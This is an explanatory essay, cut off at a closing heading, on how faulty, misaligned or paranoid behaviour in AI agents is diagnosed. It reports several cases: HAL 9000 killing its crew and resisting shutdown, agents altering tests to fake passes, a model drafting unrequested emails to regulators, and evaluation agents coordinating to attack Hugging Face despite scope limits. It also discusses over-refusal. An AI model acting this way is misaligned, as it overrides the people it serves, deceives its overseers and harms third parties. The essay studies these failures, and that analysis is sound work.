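# Detecting and correcting paranoid or faulty behaviour in autonomous AI agents

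## How an AI agent is built and why its behaviour is hard to foresee

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent with access to an office's systems can read the mail, look up an order, write to the supplier, wait for a reply and act on it without anyone approving each step. Interest in such agents began with programs that write code, and agents are now moving into ordinary business. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that hands loan approval to an agent.

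Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can also fail in ways that older software could not. It can start treating those it works with as enemies, pursue a goal nobody set, or break down. Its builders want to predict these failures and correct them without disrupting the rest of the agent's behaviour.

### HAL 9000

The best-known case is the fictional computer HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL reports that a unit in the communications antenna is about to fail. The astronauts retrieve the unit and find nothing wrong with it, and neither does a twin computer on Earth. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, cuts off the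 sleeping crew's life support and locks Bowman out. Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL by removing its modules one by one.

Kubrick leaves HAL's motive open, but Clarke gives one in his novel of the same year and explains it more fully in the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's makers built it for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment". Officials then ordered it to hide from Bowman and Poole that the mission's true purpose was to investigate an alien monolith. In the sequel, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts it and concludes that this contradiction made it paranoid.

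One rule requires HAL to report truthfully and in full, and another forbids it to tell the two astronauts about the monolith. While they are alive and working with HAL, it has to break one of these rules whether it speaks or stays silent. Once they are dead, HAL can satisfy both because there is nobody left to inform or deceive. Each rule is sensible on its own, but neither gives any weight to the crew's lives.

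Garfinkel (1997), writing in Wired, gives a different account, in which HAL had to protect its passengers and also complete the secret mission. In this account, the two duties did not conflict until the crew planned to switch HAL off, which made them a danger to the mission. Withdrawing the order to keep the monolith secret would resolve the conflict Clarke describes, but it would not be enough to resolve this one, because someone would still have to rank the crew above the mission. Bowman and Poole cannot tell which repair HAL needs, because their only evidence is a wrong report about an antenna.

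HAL calls its series "foolproof and incapable of error". *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998) examines this claim in a chapter on reliable computing and fault tolerance by the computer engineer Ravishankar Iyer. According to Stork's introduction, reproduced in *HAL Origins*, Iyer found that engineers could make the hardware of a machine like HAL reliable even for a long space mission, but that the methods that work for hardware work less well for software. Stork thought this was a serious barrier, though not an insurmountable one.

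The gap arises from how engineers make hardware reliable. Iyer, Patel and colleagues (1991) trace the subject back to John von Neumann's question of how to build a reliable computer from unreliable components, and redundancy is a large part of the answer. If three computers each fail with probability *p* during a mission, independently of one another, and the system follows their majority vote, the vote goes wrong only if at least two fail. The probability of that is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so the system is less than a thirtieth as likely to fail as a single computer.

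The calculation assumes that the computers fail independently. A worn-out chip in one computer doesn't affect the chips in the other two, but a mistake in the program is in all three copies, so the same input triggers it in all three at once and they all vote for the same wrong answer. Prokop (2023), NASA's technical fellow for software, calls this common-cause failure and treats it as a standing problem for spacecraft that replicate their hardware. One remedy in the survey by Iyer and colleagues is design diversity, in which separate teams write separate programs for the same job. This helps to the extent that the teams make different mistakes. On Clarke's account, it would not have helped much aboard Discovery, because every version would have received the same two orders.

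Three questions come out of the story for anyone who builds an agent.

There was at least one early sign that could have warned HAL's designers. In the chess chapter, which *HAL Origins* also reproduces, Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, points out that HAL misstates a move in its game against Poole. It announces "Queen to Bishop three" when the correct call is "Bishop six", and Poole resigns without checking. Campbell cannot say whether Kubrick intended the mistake, but Poole's reaction is believable because the 9000 series had a perfect record, and nobody looks for errors in a machine that has never made one. Anyone who had read both of HAL's orders together and asked what they would lead to could also have found the conflict between them.

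A proof of soundness would have shown only that the program did what was specified. If the orders themselves conflicted, a program that carried them out perfectly would still have been dangerous, because the crew's death satisfied both orders.

Bowman cannot switch off HAL's hostility alone, so he switches off HAL's higher functions, and speech and memory decay along with the intention to kill. In the novel *2010*, the shutdown has left lasting damage, and HAL has to communicate through text on a screen after the restart.

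### The loop

A real agent is simpler in outline than HAL. Suppose a manager, Priya, asks an agent to collect the March sales figures from Anna, Ben and Tom and enter them in one spreadsheet by Friday.

1. A small control program assembles the context, which is all the text that the language model will receive at this step: the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool (search mail, send mail, edit spreadsheet) and Priya's request.
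2. The model produces a short text in reply. It contains some reasoning and a request to use a tool, here a search of the mail for March figures.
3. The control program runs the search and adds the result to the context. Anna and Ben have sent their numbers; Tom has not.
4. The model receives the longer context and produces the next request, to enter the two sets of figures. On the following pass it produces a reminder to Tom.
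5. Tom answers that he would like the agent to leave his figures alone until he has checked them. His answer goes into the context as well, and the loop comes round again.

The agent now has several courses open. It can wait, ask Tom how long he needs, or warn Priya that the table will be late. It can also look for the numbers in Tom's old mail without asking him, or write to Priya that Tom is obstructing the work. Its tools allow all of these. Yet the control program, leaving out error handling and limits on cost, amounts to this:

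```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a final answer: stop
    result = run_tool(output)
    context = context + output + result
```

None of these lines deals with a reluctant colleague. Everything that matters for Tom happens inside `model`.

Many agents follow this pattern, which is called ReAct, for "reason and act". Huo and colleagues call the record of a run its trajectory. For each step, the trajectory contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action the software took, and what the environment returned. Engineers can collect this record from any agent, and many failures are visible only there. But the record may not explain why the agent acted as it did, because the written reasoning is also an output of the model, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it produced the action.

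### Weights, activations and training

The model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets them, and they stay the same until someone trains the network again. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes anew as it processes each input.

A network with two weights can show both. Its only output is the probability that the agent complains to Priya about a colleague. The input *x*₁ is 1 if the colleague has refused a request and 0 if not; *x*₂ is 1 if the deadline is near and 0 if not. The weights are *w*₁ = 0.4 and *w*₂ = 0.3. The network computes the sum *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, which is an activation, and converts it to a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The colleague, Tom, has refused a request and the Friday deadline is near, so *s* = 0.7 and *p* is about 0.67.

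Training changes the weights by example. The trainer presents an input together with the answer she wants, *y*, here 0 for "do not complain". She then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ − η(*p* − *y*)*x*ᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.5 the weights drop to about 0.07 and −0.03, and the probability of a complaint about Tom drops from 0.67 to 0.51. More rounds would lower it further. But the correction has also moved a case that the trainer never presented. When a deadline is near and nobody has refused anything, the probability of a complaint was 0.57 before the lesson and is 0.49 after it, because the two cases share a weight. Here the side effect happens to be welcome. Nothing in the formula makes it so.

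A language model has billions of numerical weights, and nobody has labelled its inputs with concepts such as "refusal" or "deadline". It receives text as tokens (words or parts of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the longest phase of training, developers adjust the weights until the network predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of text. They then shape the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights again. Fine-tuning uses examples of good answers, or tasks on which a successful attempt earns a score and the training procedure makes similar attempts more likely.

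Training gives an agent a disposition, meaning what it would do across a range of situations, including those it has not met. Developers choose the examples and scores used in training, but they do not choose each weight individually. The file of weights is a list of numbers, with no entry for a particular colleague or for colleagues in general.

Priya's company can write "be considerate to colleagues" into the standing instructions, but that sentence is text in the context, just like Tom's mail, and the weights determine what effect it has. Developers train models to follow such instructions ahead of anything in the mail, so that priority also depends on the weights. Ordinary code around the model can enforce a hard limit, for instance through a mail tool that refuses addresses outside the company, but it doesn't determine what the agent would choose to do within that limit.

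### Where a conventional program differs

Priya could have used a conventional program to send the reminders, with a line such as `if days_late > 3: send_reminder(colleague)`. Suppose the programmer typed `<` instead of `>`. Colleagues who are on time now receive reminders, and Tom, who is a week late, receives none. The programmer runs the program again on the same data, gets the same wrong result, finds the line and changes one character. The change doesn't affect the part of the program that adds up the figures.

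Large conventional programs are also hard to get right. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Torres-Pomales, 2000), a tutorial for NASA, starts from engineers' inability to produce error-free software and names complexity as the root cause of design errors. Hand-written rules don't make behaviour predictable either. Deep Blue could search up to 200 million chess positions a second, and Campbell's *HAL Origins* recounts that in the first game of the 1996 match it played a pawn sacrifice that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, did not expect from a computer. But its builders had written the search procedure, and when it lost the last game with its pieces trapped, Campbell could identify the weakness as a failure to recognise the danger many moves earlier, when it was still avoidable.

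So both agents and older software can surprise engineers, but they differ in what engineers find when they look for the cause. An agent's complaint about Tom also has a complete causal history, and an engineer with the same weights, context and random choices could in principle recompute every number in it. She would find billions of correct multiplications and no wrong instruction to change. Researchers can read some properties from activations, but these measurements can mislead, whereas a line of source code specifies what the machine will do.

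The loop makes an agent's behaviour even harder to foresee. Huo and colleagues contrast traditional software, which returns the same output for the same input, with agents, whose actions change the environment they then respond to. The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next even if nothing has changed between them. Runs often exceed 40 steps when an agent works on a reported problem in a software project. If an agent had five plausible actions at each of 40 steps, there would be about 9 × 10²⁷ different runs, and a testing team could see only a tiny fraction of them. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being sound, about a third of 40-step runs would still contain at least one unsound step.

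Many of those slips do no harm because an agent can notice a mistake and correct it, but others grow. A conventional program often halts with an error message where it fails, while an agent, as Huo and colleagues describe, can misread an instruction in its first step and carry on without any outward sign until the consequences show much later. In Priya's office, the agent might make the small mistake of taking Tom's request for time as a refusal. Each later message from Tom then arrives in a context that already contains the words "Tom refuses to cooperate", and the model uses that context to produce its next action. Priya sees only the complaint that lands in her inbox on Thursday, and she cannot tell from it whether the agent has a defect or has merely taken her Friday deadline more seriously than she meant.

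## Faulty, pathological, misaligned or merely inconvenient

If Priya now complains about the agent, she may mean one of four things, and each calls for a different response. The agent may be faulty, meaning that it has a defect someone should find and remove. Its behaviour may be pathological, meaning that it departs from its design in a persistent pattern that ordinary correction doesn't stop. Telling it again to be patient with Tom won't help then, and someone has to find out what keeps the pattern going. The agent may be misaligned, meaning that it competently pursues an end its designers did not intend, such as meeting deadlines however much this harms colleagues. The remedy is to change the training that produced that end. Or the agent may be merely inconvenient. Perhaps Tom really is obstructing the work and Priya would have preferred not to hear about it, in which case the agent needs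 no repair.

These four categories can overlap. A badly chosen training score, for instance, is a fault that may produce a misaligned agent. But an operator who confuses the categories can do damage, such as by retraining an agent that was right to complain and so removing a behaviour worth keeping.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats faults, errors and failures as the threats to a dependable system. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that others then see. In the reminder program where the programmer typed `<` for `>`, the fault is the wrong character, the error is the wrong list of late colleagues in the computer's memory, and the failure is the reminder that Tom never receives. A fault doesn't always lead to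 a failure. A faulty line that never runs causes no error, and the wrong list causes no failure if someone corrects it before the mail goes out.

The same paper lists four means of dealing with faults: prevention, tolerance, removal and forecasting. A fault in the agent's weights might, for example, make it likely to interpret a request for more time as a refusal.

- Prevention would have meant training it on colleagues who are slow but willing.
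- Tolerance means accepting that the fault exists and containing it, for instance by having Priya approve every complaint before it goes out.
- Removal means fine-tuning the weights.
- Forecasting means estimating how often the misreading will occur across the whole office.

Deleting the sentence "Tom refuses to cooperate" from the context is also a form of fault tolerance. It removes the error but not the fault that caused it, so the agent may write the same sentence about Anna next month.

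The fault is the hardest link in the causal chain to identify in an agent, because nobody can point to one wrong weight and the cause may lie further back. For example, if the training score rewarded complaints, the training set-up failed, and that failure became a fault in the agent. Engineers can trace such a chain back a long way, but in practice they stop at something they can change.

Calling something a failure also presupposes a standard. Avizienis and colleagues define a system's function as what people intend it to do, but an agent's makers, its operator and the people it deals with may intend different things.

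### Whether a program can be disordered

Psychiatrists also have to separate unwelcome behaviour from defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) identifies Jerome Wakefield's "harmful dysfunction" account as the most widely discussed definition of disorder. On this account, a condition is a disorder if it harms the person by the standards of their culture and results from an internal mechanism's inability to perform its natural function. A natural function is an effect that helps explain why the mechanism evolved. A heart that cannot pump blood is therefore dysfunctional, but being unable to fly with our arms is not a dysfunction, because arms did not evolve for flight.

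Wakefield and the philosopher David Papineau also compared minds with software, and their reasoning gives an argument that a program can be disordered:

1. A disorder requires a mechanism that fails to perform its function.
2. An agent has functions, because people built and trained it to produce certain effects.
3. These functions can fail while all the hardware works.
4. So an agent can be disordered although nothing is wrong with the machine it runs on.

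Critics of Wakefield dispute the opening premise even for people. Some conditions may be a mismatch between a person and her surroundings. Others, according to what psychologists call the network model, consist of symptoms that keep one another going without an underlying defect. That model suits an agent quite well, since one suspicious sentence in the context can lead to more, whether or not the weights are defective.

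AI agents did not evolve, so the premise that they have functions needs a basis other than natural selection. Fagerberg (2022) provides one in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*, defining an artefact's function as an effect that made a causal difference in its design.

The premise about hardware rests on an example from Papineau. Two people use the same word processor, one on a PC and the other on a Macintosh. Whenever either tries to double-space a highlighted passage, the program deletes it. Both machines execute the code correctly, so the fault is in the software alone. Papineau and Wakefield concluded that a mind can likewise be disordered in a healthy brain. Fagerberg accepts the point about computers but denies that it applies to minds.

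Her reason is that software and hardware get their functions separately. The hardware's designers wanted a machine that runs any code accurately, and they may never have thought about double-spacing. So when the computer fails to double-space, the hardware has not failed, even though the failure happens in it. She compares this to a pianist who correctly plays a piece that lasts four minutes when the composer meant it to last five. Nobody designed the mind, however. Evolution selected brains partly because they produce fear in danger, so when fear fails, the brain has failed. Fagerberg extends this to learned abilities such as reading, because learning alters the brain directly and nobody writes out the instructions beforehand.

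The argument about programs still holds for the chips despite this objection, because they do their job of multiplying correctly. But a trained agent is more like the brain as Fagerberg describes it than like a word processor, because training changes the weights directly, without anyone first writing the agent's abilities as code. By her reasoning, a trained ability is a function of the weights, so if the ability fails, the weights have failed. An engineer could still find that a misleading context had caused a sound network to go wrong, but could not claim that the network was sound and only the agent's "mind" was disordered.

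The function of a trained ability is harder to settle. Suppose developers train an agent to repair programs and score an attempt as a success if the program's tests pass. The agent makes an honest repair in 60 of 100 attempts, and 30 of those pass. It alters the tests in the other 40, and 38 of those pass. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the 68 successful attempts, 56% of which were cheats. The agent is working properly if its function is whatever training selected, but if its function is to produce working programs, as the developers intended, it failed in more than half of the attempts scored as successes.

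Fagerberg's definition refers to intentional design, which favours the makers' intention. But it also requires that the effect made a causal difference, which favours the training history, because a wish that never reached the examples or the score had no effect on the weights. The makers' intention is probably best used to decide what counts as a failure, and the training history to find the fault, which in this example is in the score.

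Wakefield's harm condition needs more adjustment, because in his account the harm falls on the person who has the disorder. Nobody has shown that an agent can be harmed, so for agents the harm must fall on users or bystanders. "Disorder" then comes close to meaning "behaviour that other people dislike", and psychiatry has a bad record of confusing the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have found homophobia and misogyny among the values built into psychiatric diagnostic manuals. Anyone who calls an agent disordered should therefore be able to name the function that failed.

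### Lists of machine disorders

Isaac Asimov coined the word "robopsychology" for his fiction, and researchers later took up the idea. Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, looked for "fault modes" that distinguish autonomous systems from other automation. He traced them to a shortage of time and information. A system that chooses its own actions cannot examine every option, so it relies on shortcuts, which fail in characteristic ways. For instance, no practical method is certain to detect every conflict between goals. Atkinson, like Garfinkel, reads HAL's killings as the result of such a conflict, which HAL settled by relaxing a default rule. He also describes "indifference", which an observer might call apathy, where a system drops a person's request because it ranks other goals higher.

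Atkinson expected the human analogy to have limits. Ashrafian (2016), in *Can artificial intelligences suffer from mental illness?*, took it more literally and argued that a machine would need some level of consciousness, sentience and rationality to be mentally ill. On a functional account like Wakefield's, dysfunction requires none of these.

In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) list 32 AI dysfunctions along seven axes, from failures of knowledge to failures of values. They started with failures that researchers had already named, such as fabricated facts and reward hacking (earning a score in a way the designers did not intend). They then looked for recurring patterns in public reports of strange AI behaviour from laboratories, preprints, blogs and journalists, and grouped these patterns using psychiatric diagnosis as a template. Finally, they refined the categories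 and kept those that were persistent and patterned, significantly impaired function or alignment, and had a plausible cause specific to AI.

One entry, Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome, covers systems whose moral vigilance is so rigid that they can no longer do their work. Watson and Hessami attribute it to overly aggressive safety training. Another, Goal-Genesis Delirium, covers agents that invent and pursue goals nobody requested.

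To test whether people could apply the labels consistently, Watson and Hessami gave 12 colleagues short descriptions of 20 real incidents, each with three disorders to choose from. On average, the raters agreed with the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Twelve people guessing at random would reach about 48%, because each rater's own vote helps decide which answer is most popular. Agreement was therefore above chance, but the group was small and choosing among three labels is much easier than choosing among 32. Two raters who described themselves as experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

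The choice of incidents is a bigger problem. Watson and Hessami define a pathology as something beyond isolated errors or simple bugs, but their 20 incidents include the faulty trading code that cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 and a caching error that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Both look like ordinary bugs, but the raters could not classify them that way because every option was a disorder.

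Names like "delirium" can also be criticised as anthropomorphic. Watson and Hessami reply that the framework is "analogical, not literal" and makes no claim about consciousness or suffering. This answers the objection that they attribute minds to machines, but an investigator guided by the names may still look for the cause in the wrong place. In another of the 20 incidents, a May 2025 test, the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Opus had broad instructions to act boldly and drafted emails to regulators about a fictitious fraud in a drug trial. All three diagnoses offered were of faults in the model, although the instruction to act boldly is an obvious possible cause.

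A label is useful if it helps predict what an agent will do next or which repair will work. Raters can agree on a label that does neither. Psychiatry has struggled with this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widespread view, even among psychiatrists, that research based on the field's standard categories gives inconsistent results and that the categories have problems with predictive validity.

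Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome meets this standard fairly well. It predicts that the agent will refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and it suggests easing the safety training, though the plain term "over-refusal" would do the same. Goal-Genesis Delirium does worse, because an unrequested goal can come from a training score, a careless instruction or another agent's message, and each needs a different repair. Watson and Hessami describe their list as preliminary and in need of extensive empirical testing. For now it is a useful checklist, but an engineer who finds a match still has to look for the cause.

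### Four cases

These distinctions are easier to judge in specific examples of behaviour. In the table, "trained" means that the agent did what its training rewarded, and "meant" means that it did what its makers intended.

| What the agent does | As trained? | As meant? | As the operator wanted? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes when Anna's spreadsheet has an unexpected format | No | No | No | The code that reads the file |
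| Alters the tests instead of repairing the program | Yes | No | It seems so until someone checks | The score, then the weights |
| Refuses to move April sales into March to deceive investors | Yes | Yes | No | The order |
| Stops to ask whether Tom's row may stay empty | Yes | Yes | Not if she is in a hurry | Perhaps the wording of the request |

The crash is only a fault in the engineering sense, because it can be repaired in the code without changing the agent's disposition. Altering the tests is misalignment. It can also become pathological if it persists after correction, for instance if the developers lock the test files and the agent finds another way to fake a pass, because blocking each method doesn't change the disposition behind it.

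The refusal and the question are inconvenient and may well be correct, but they can also be mistaken. If the April sales belong in March because someone entered them late, the agent has refused an honest correction. Priya can check by showing it the delivery notes. If it accepts them and makes the change, it was working from incomplete information. If it keeps alleging fraud whatever evidence she produces, she has reason to suspect a defect, possibly paranoia. Questions need a similar check, since an agent that asks about every cell in the spreadsheet is useless.

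The operator who gave the order is badly placed to decide whether the agent's refusal was faulty, pathological, misaligned or merely inconvenient. A manager who wants the sales moved will see the refusal as a malfunction and may report it as one. The agent's makers can settle many cases in advance by specifying when it should refuse or ask, so that others can judge its conduct against the specification instead of someone's annoyance. But makers have interests too, and an agent can do exactly what they meant and still wrong a third party. When outsiders bear the harm, the makers and the operator should not be the only judges. Courts and regulators already have this role when the wrongdoer is a person or a company.

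How far an agent goes on its own judgement also matters. If it refuses to falsify the accounts and has misread the situation, Priya loses some time and can do the job herself. If it writes to a regulator, as Claude Opus tried to do, the same mistake can harm innocent people. The case for calling a behaviour correct but inconvenient is therefore much stronger when the agent refuses or asks than when it acts against someone.

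### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through a shared software store, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

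Hostility does not seem to have driven the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the models had acted with malicious intent and described them as trying to solve the evaluation problem. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had already found a shortcut to the secret strings, but they assumed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any string obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

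The tasks were certainly part of the cause. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, and they found that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

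There is also a strong case that the test environment and the people running it were at fault. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products, and it was not running the monitors that read agents' reasoning on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warning signs.

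The agents had clear instructions to use only the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the group made this worse, because agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. One agent that OpenAI describes had stopped over the question of authorisation, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Anderson adds that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. A few read the messages and declined to take part.

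Those refusals are evidence that the task and the environment were not solely to blame. An agent with an impossible task could have reported that it was impossible. The hundredfold drop is the best evidence for blaming the environment, since it came from changing the agents' surroundings and not their weights. But it shows how well good surroundings contain the disposition, which remains when they are missing. On the evidence so far, the main fault lay in the agents' disposition. The impossible tasks brought it out, and the missing safeguards let it become a failure that another company had to deal with. "Misalignment" describes it better than "breakdown", because the agents planned and cooperated competently to get a passing score.

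How the disposition arose is less certain. OpenAI reports that elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the attack. No outsider has confirmed this, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the training or whether the safeguards were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause.

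OpenAI is isolating its test computers more strictly and now requires monitoring when its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. It is also expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An operator who penalises every request for clarification as a defect would train agents not to ask.

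## Paranoia as a fault of inference

An agent can do damage because it wrongly concludes that someone is working against it, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face do not seem to have thought of anyone as an enemy. If Priya's agent decides that Tom is sabotaging the sales table, it may complain about him, lock him out of the file or hide its work from him. Each of these steps could make sense if the agent were right about Tom.

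### What counts as paranoid

An agent's behaviour is paranoid if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent believes that others are hostile, and the evidence it has does not support this.
2. Contrary evidence does not shift the belief.
3. The agent acts on the belief.

"Belief" here means a claim that the agent relies on when it chooses its actions. It implies nothing about whether the agent feels afraid.

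Justified suspicion does not meet the first condition. For example, an agent that pays invoices should be suspicious when a supplier's bank details change by email just before a large payment. An agent that takes Tom's request for time as hostile, but drops the idea when he explains, has made an ordinary mistake. If it keeps suspecting him but treats him no differently, it has a defect that has not yet harmed anyone. Suspecting that it is being tested is a separate matter, because an agent can do so without thinking anyone is hostile.

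HAL's suspicion of the astronauts was only partly justified. It had read their lips, so it had excellent evidence that they might disconnect it. But it had no evidence that they wanted to harm the mission, since they were only reacting to its wrong report about the antenna. An agent that confuses these two beliefs may treat an ordinary shutdown as an attack.

Overgeneralised fear can look like paranoia from outside. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, calls a machine neurotic if its behaviour follows a coherent internal logic but looks counterproductive to an observer who knows the real situation. He focuses mainly on experiences that affect later behaviour too strongly. A robot that has learned to associate red with fire, for example, may treat a harmless red car as dangerous.

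Howard built a small simulation in which an agent looks for food on a 10-by-10 grid. Some of the food is poisonous, and a bad meal leaves bad memories that make the agent's planner penalise certain cells more heavily. In one episode the agent takes 12 moves to reach a food cell that it could have reached in 10, although it can see the whole grid, including the shorter route. Bad memories account for about 40% of the total penalty that the planner assigns to the route it takes.

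Howard calls this agent's behaviour a "phobia", which fits better than "paranoia" because the agent has no belief about anyone's intentions. Its fear also persists, because an agent that stays away from a place never finds out that the place is safe. Howard suggests making the agent try again. That would not be enough for an agent that suspects Tom, because it already deals with him every day and may take whatever he does as further proof against him.

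Most of the other neuroses in Howard's catalogue are forms of indecision. For example, an agent with two equally short routes may keep switching between them if it replans at every step. A rule that commits it to a choice for a few steps would stop this. Howard thinks such patches treat only symptoms, and he proposes searching for situations that bring out the worst behaviour and then retraining the agent on them. His evidence so far comes from one simple kind of simulation, and he has not tested this approach.

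### A missing explanation

Suppose that Priya's agent enters Tom's figures in the spreadsheet every evening and finds the rows empty every morning. A hostile rival may be deleting the figures. A colleague may be deleting them because of conflicting orders, such as an instruction from Tom's manager to keep unchecked figures out of the table. Or the cause may be something else, such as a software glitch.

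Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation *H* once the agent has seen the evidence *E*:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*)

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before seeing the evidence. *P*(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true. *P*(*E*) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the explanations, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 100%. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are based on the assumptions that enemies are rare in an office, that clashing instructions are common, and that a glitch would seldom remove the same rows night after night.

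| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rival | 1% | 0.9 | 0.0090 | 4.6% |
| Colleague with conflicting orders | 20% | 0.9 | 0.1800 | 91.4% |
| Neither | 79% | 0.01 | 0.0079 | 4.0% |

Given the deletions, the probability of hostility is about 5%. The deletions are equally likely under hostility and conflicting orders, so hostility remains 20 times less likely than conflicting orders.

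An agent that never considers conflicting orders has only two priors left, which rescale to 1.25% for hostility and 98.75% for neither. The probability of hostility is then 0.01125 / (0.01125 + 0.009875), or about 53%. The agent suspects Tom because the only innocent explanation it considers fits the evidence badly, not because it has made an arithmetic error or has a particular bias against him. If the rows keep disappearing in the same way for a second, independent period, this agent becomes 99% sure of hostility, while the agent with all three explanations stays below 5%.

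A high prior can also produce paranoia. An agent that considers all three explanations but starts with a 19% probability of hostility instead of 1% also ends up at 53%. The two agents are now equally suspicious of Tom, but they respond differently to new evidence. Suppose Tom leaves a note saying that his manager told him to clear the rows, and that the probability of such a note is 0.5 if he has conflicting orders and 0.05 under either of the other explanations.

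| Agent | Hostility before the note | Hostility after the note |
|---|---|---|
| Considers all three, 1% prior | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Considers all three, 19% prior | 53% | 10% |
| Never considers conflicting orders | 53% | 53% |

The note corrects the agent with the high prior but has no effect on the agent with the missing explanation, because it supports an explanation that agent isn't considering. So a missing explanation can account for both of the first two conditions of paranoia, the unsupported belief and the resistance to evidence. A high prior alone doesn't produce the resistance, but it can if, for example, the agent also assumes that an enemy is as likely as an honest colleague to write a friendly note. The agent with the 19% prior then stays at about 54%.

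The example describes the fault, not its mechanism, because a language model does not keep a list of explanations with numbers beside them. An explanation can be "missing" even if the model has learned about it. A model may explain conflicting orders well when asked but fail to consider them in the middle of a job.

Whether the agent should act depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the probability of hostility. If locking out an innocent colleague does four times as much damage as leaving a hostile one alone, a lockout makes sense only when the probability of hostility is above 80%. At 53%, even the agent with the missing explanation should leave Tom's account alone. Asking Tom or Priya takes little effort and does little harm, so it makes sense at almost any probability.

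### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, led the work on PARRY, the first program built to be paranoid. It played a patient in a psychiatric interview conducted by teletype. The program kept variables for fear, anger and mistrust, which rose or fell depending on what the interviewer typed and in turn influenced its replies. Interviewers could also choose a weak version, with low or mild fear and anger but mild or high mistrust. In an interview excerpted in *Wallowing in the Quagmire of Language*, a later essay on psychiatry and AI, the doctor asks how people make PARRY nervous, and it answers, "People give me a funny look sometimes".

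Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) presented the program in *Artificial Paranoia* as "an actual but non-human case of paranoia". They judged such a model by input-output equivalence. Two systems are equivalent if nobody can distinguish their input-output pairs in similar situations, on the dimensions the researchers have specified.

To test this, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, had psychiatrists rate the degree of paranoia in first interviews with paranoid patients and with versions of the program. According to *Wallowing in the Quagmire of Language*, each psychiatrist interviewed one hospitalised patient and one program, without being told beforehand that a computer might be involved. The essay counts this as passing a Turing test in a limited sense.

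The test was reasonable for a simulation of a patient's conversation, but it could not show that the program and the patients were suspicious for the same reason. PARRY's makers had written the suspicion into the program, so it did not come from a wrong conclusion about the people around it. PARRY's paranoia was not a fault, because the program was working as they intended. A transcript that sounds paranoid does not show why an agent is suspicious, so an engineer also has to change the evidence, as Tom's note does, and see whether the suspicion changes with it.

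### The vending machines

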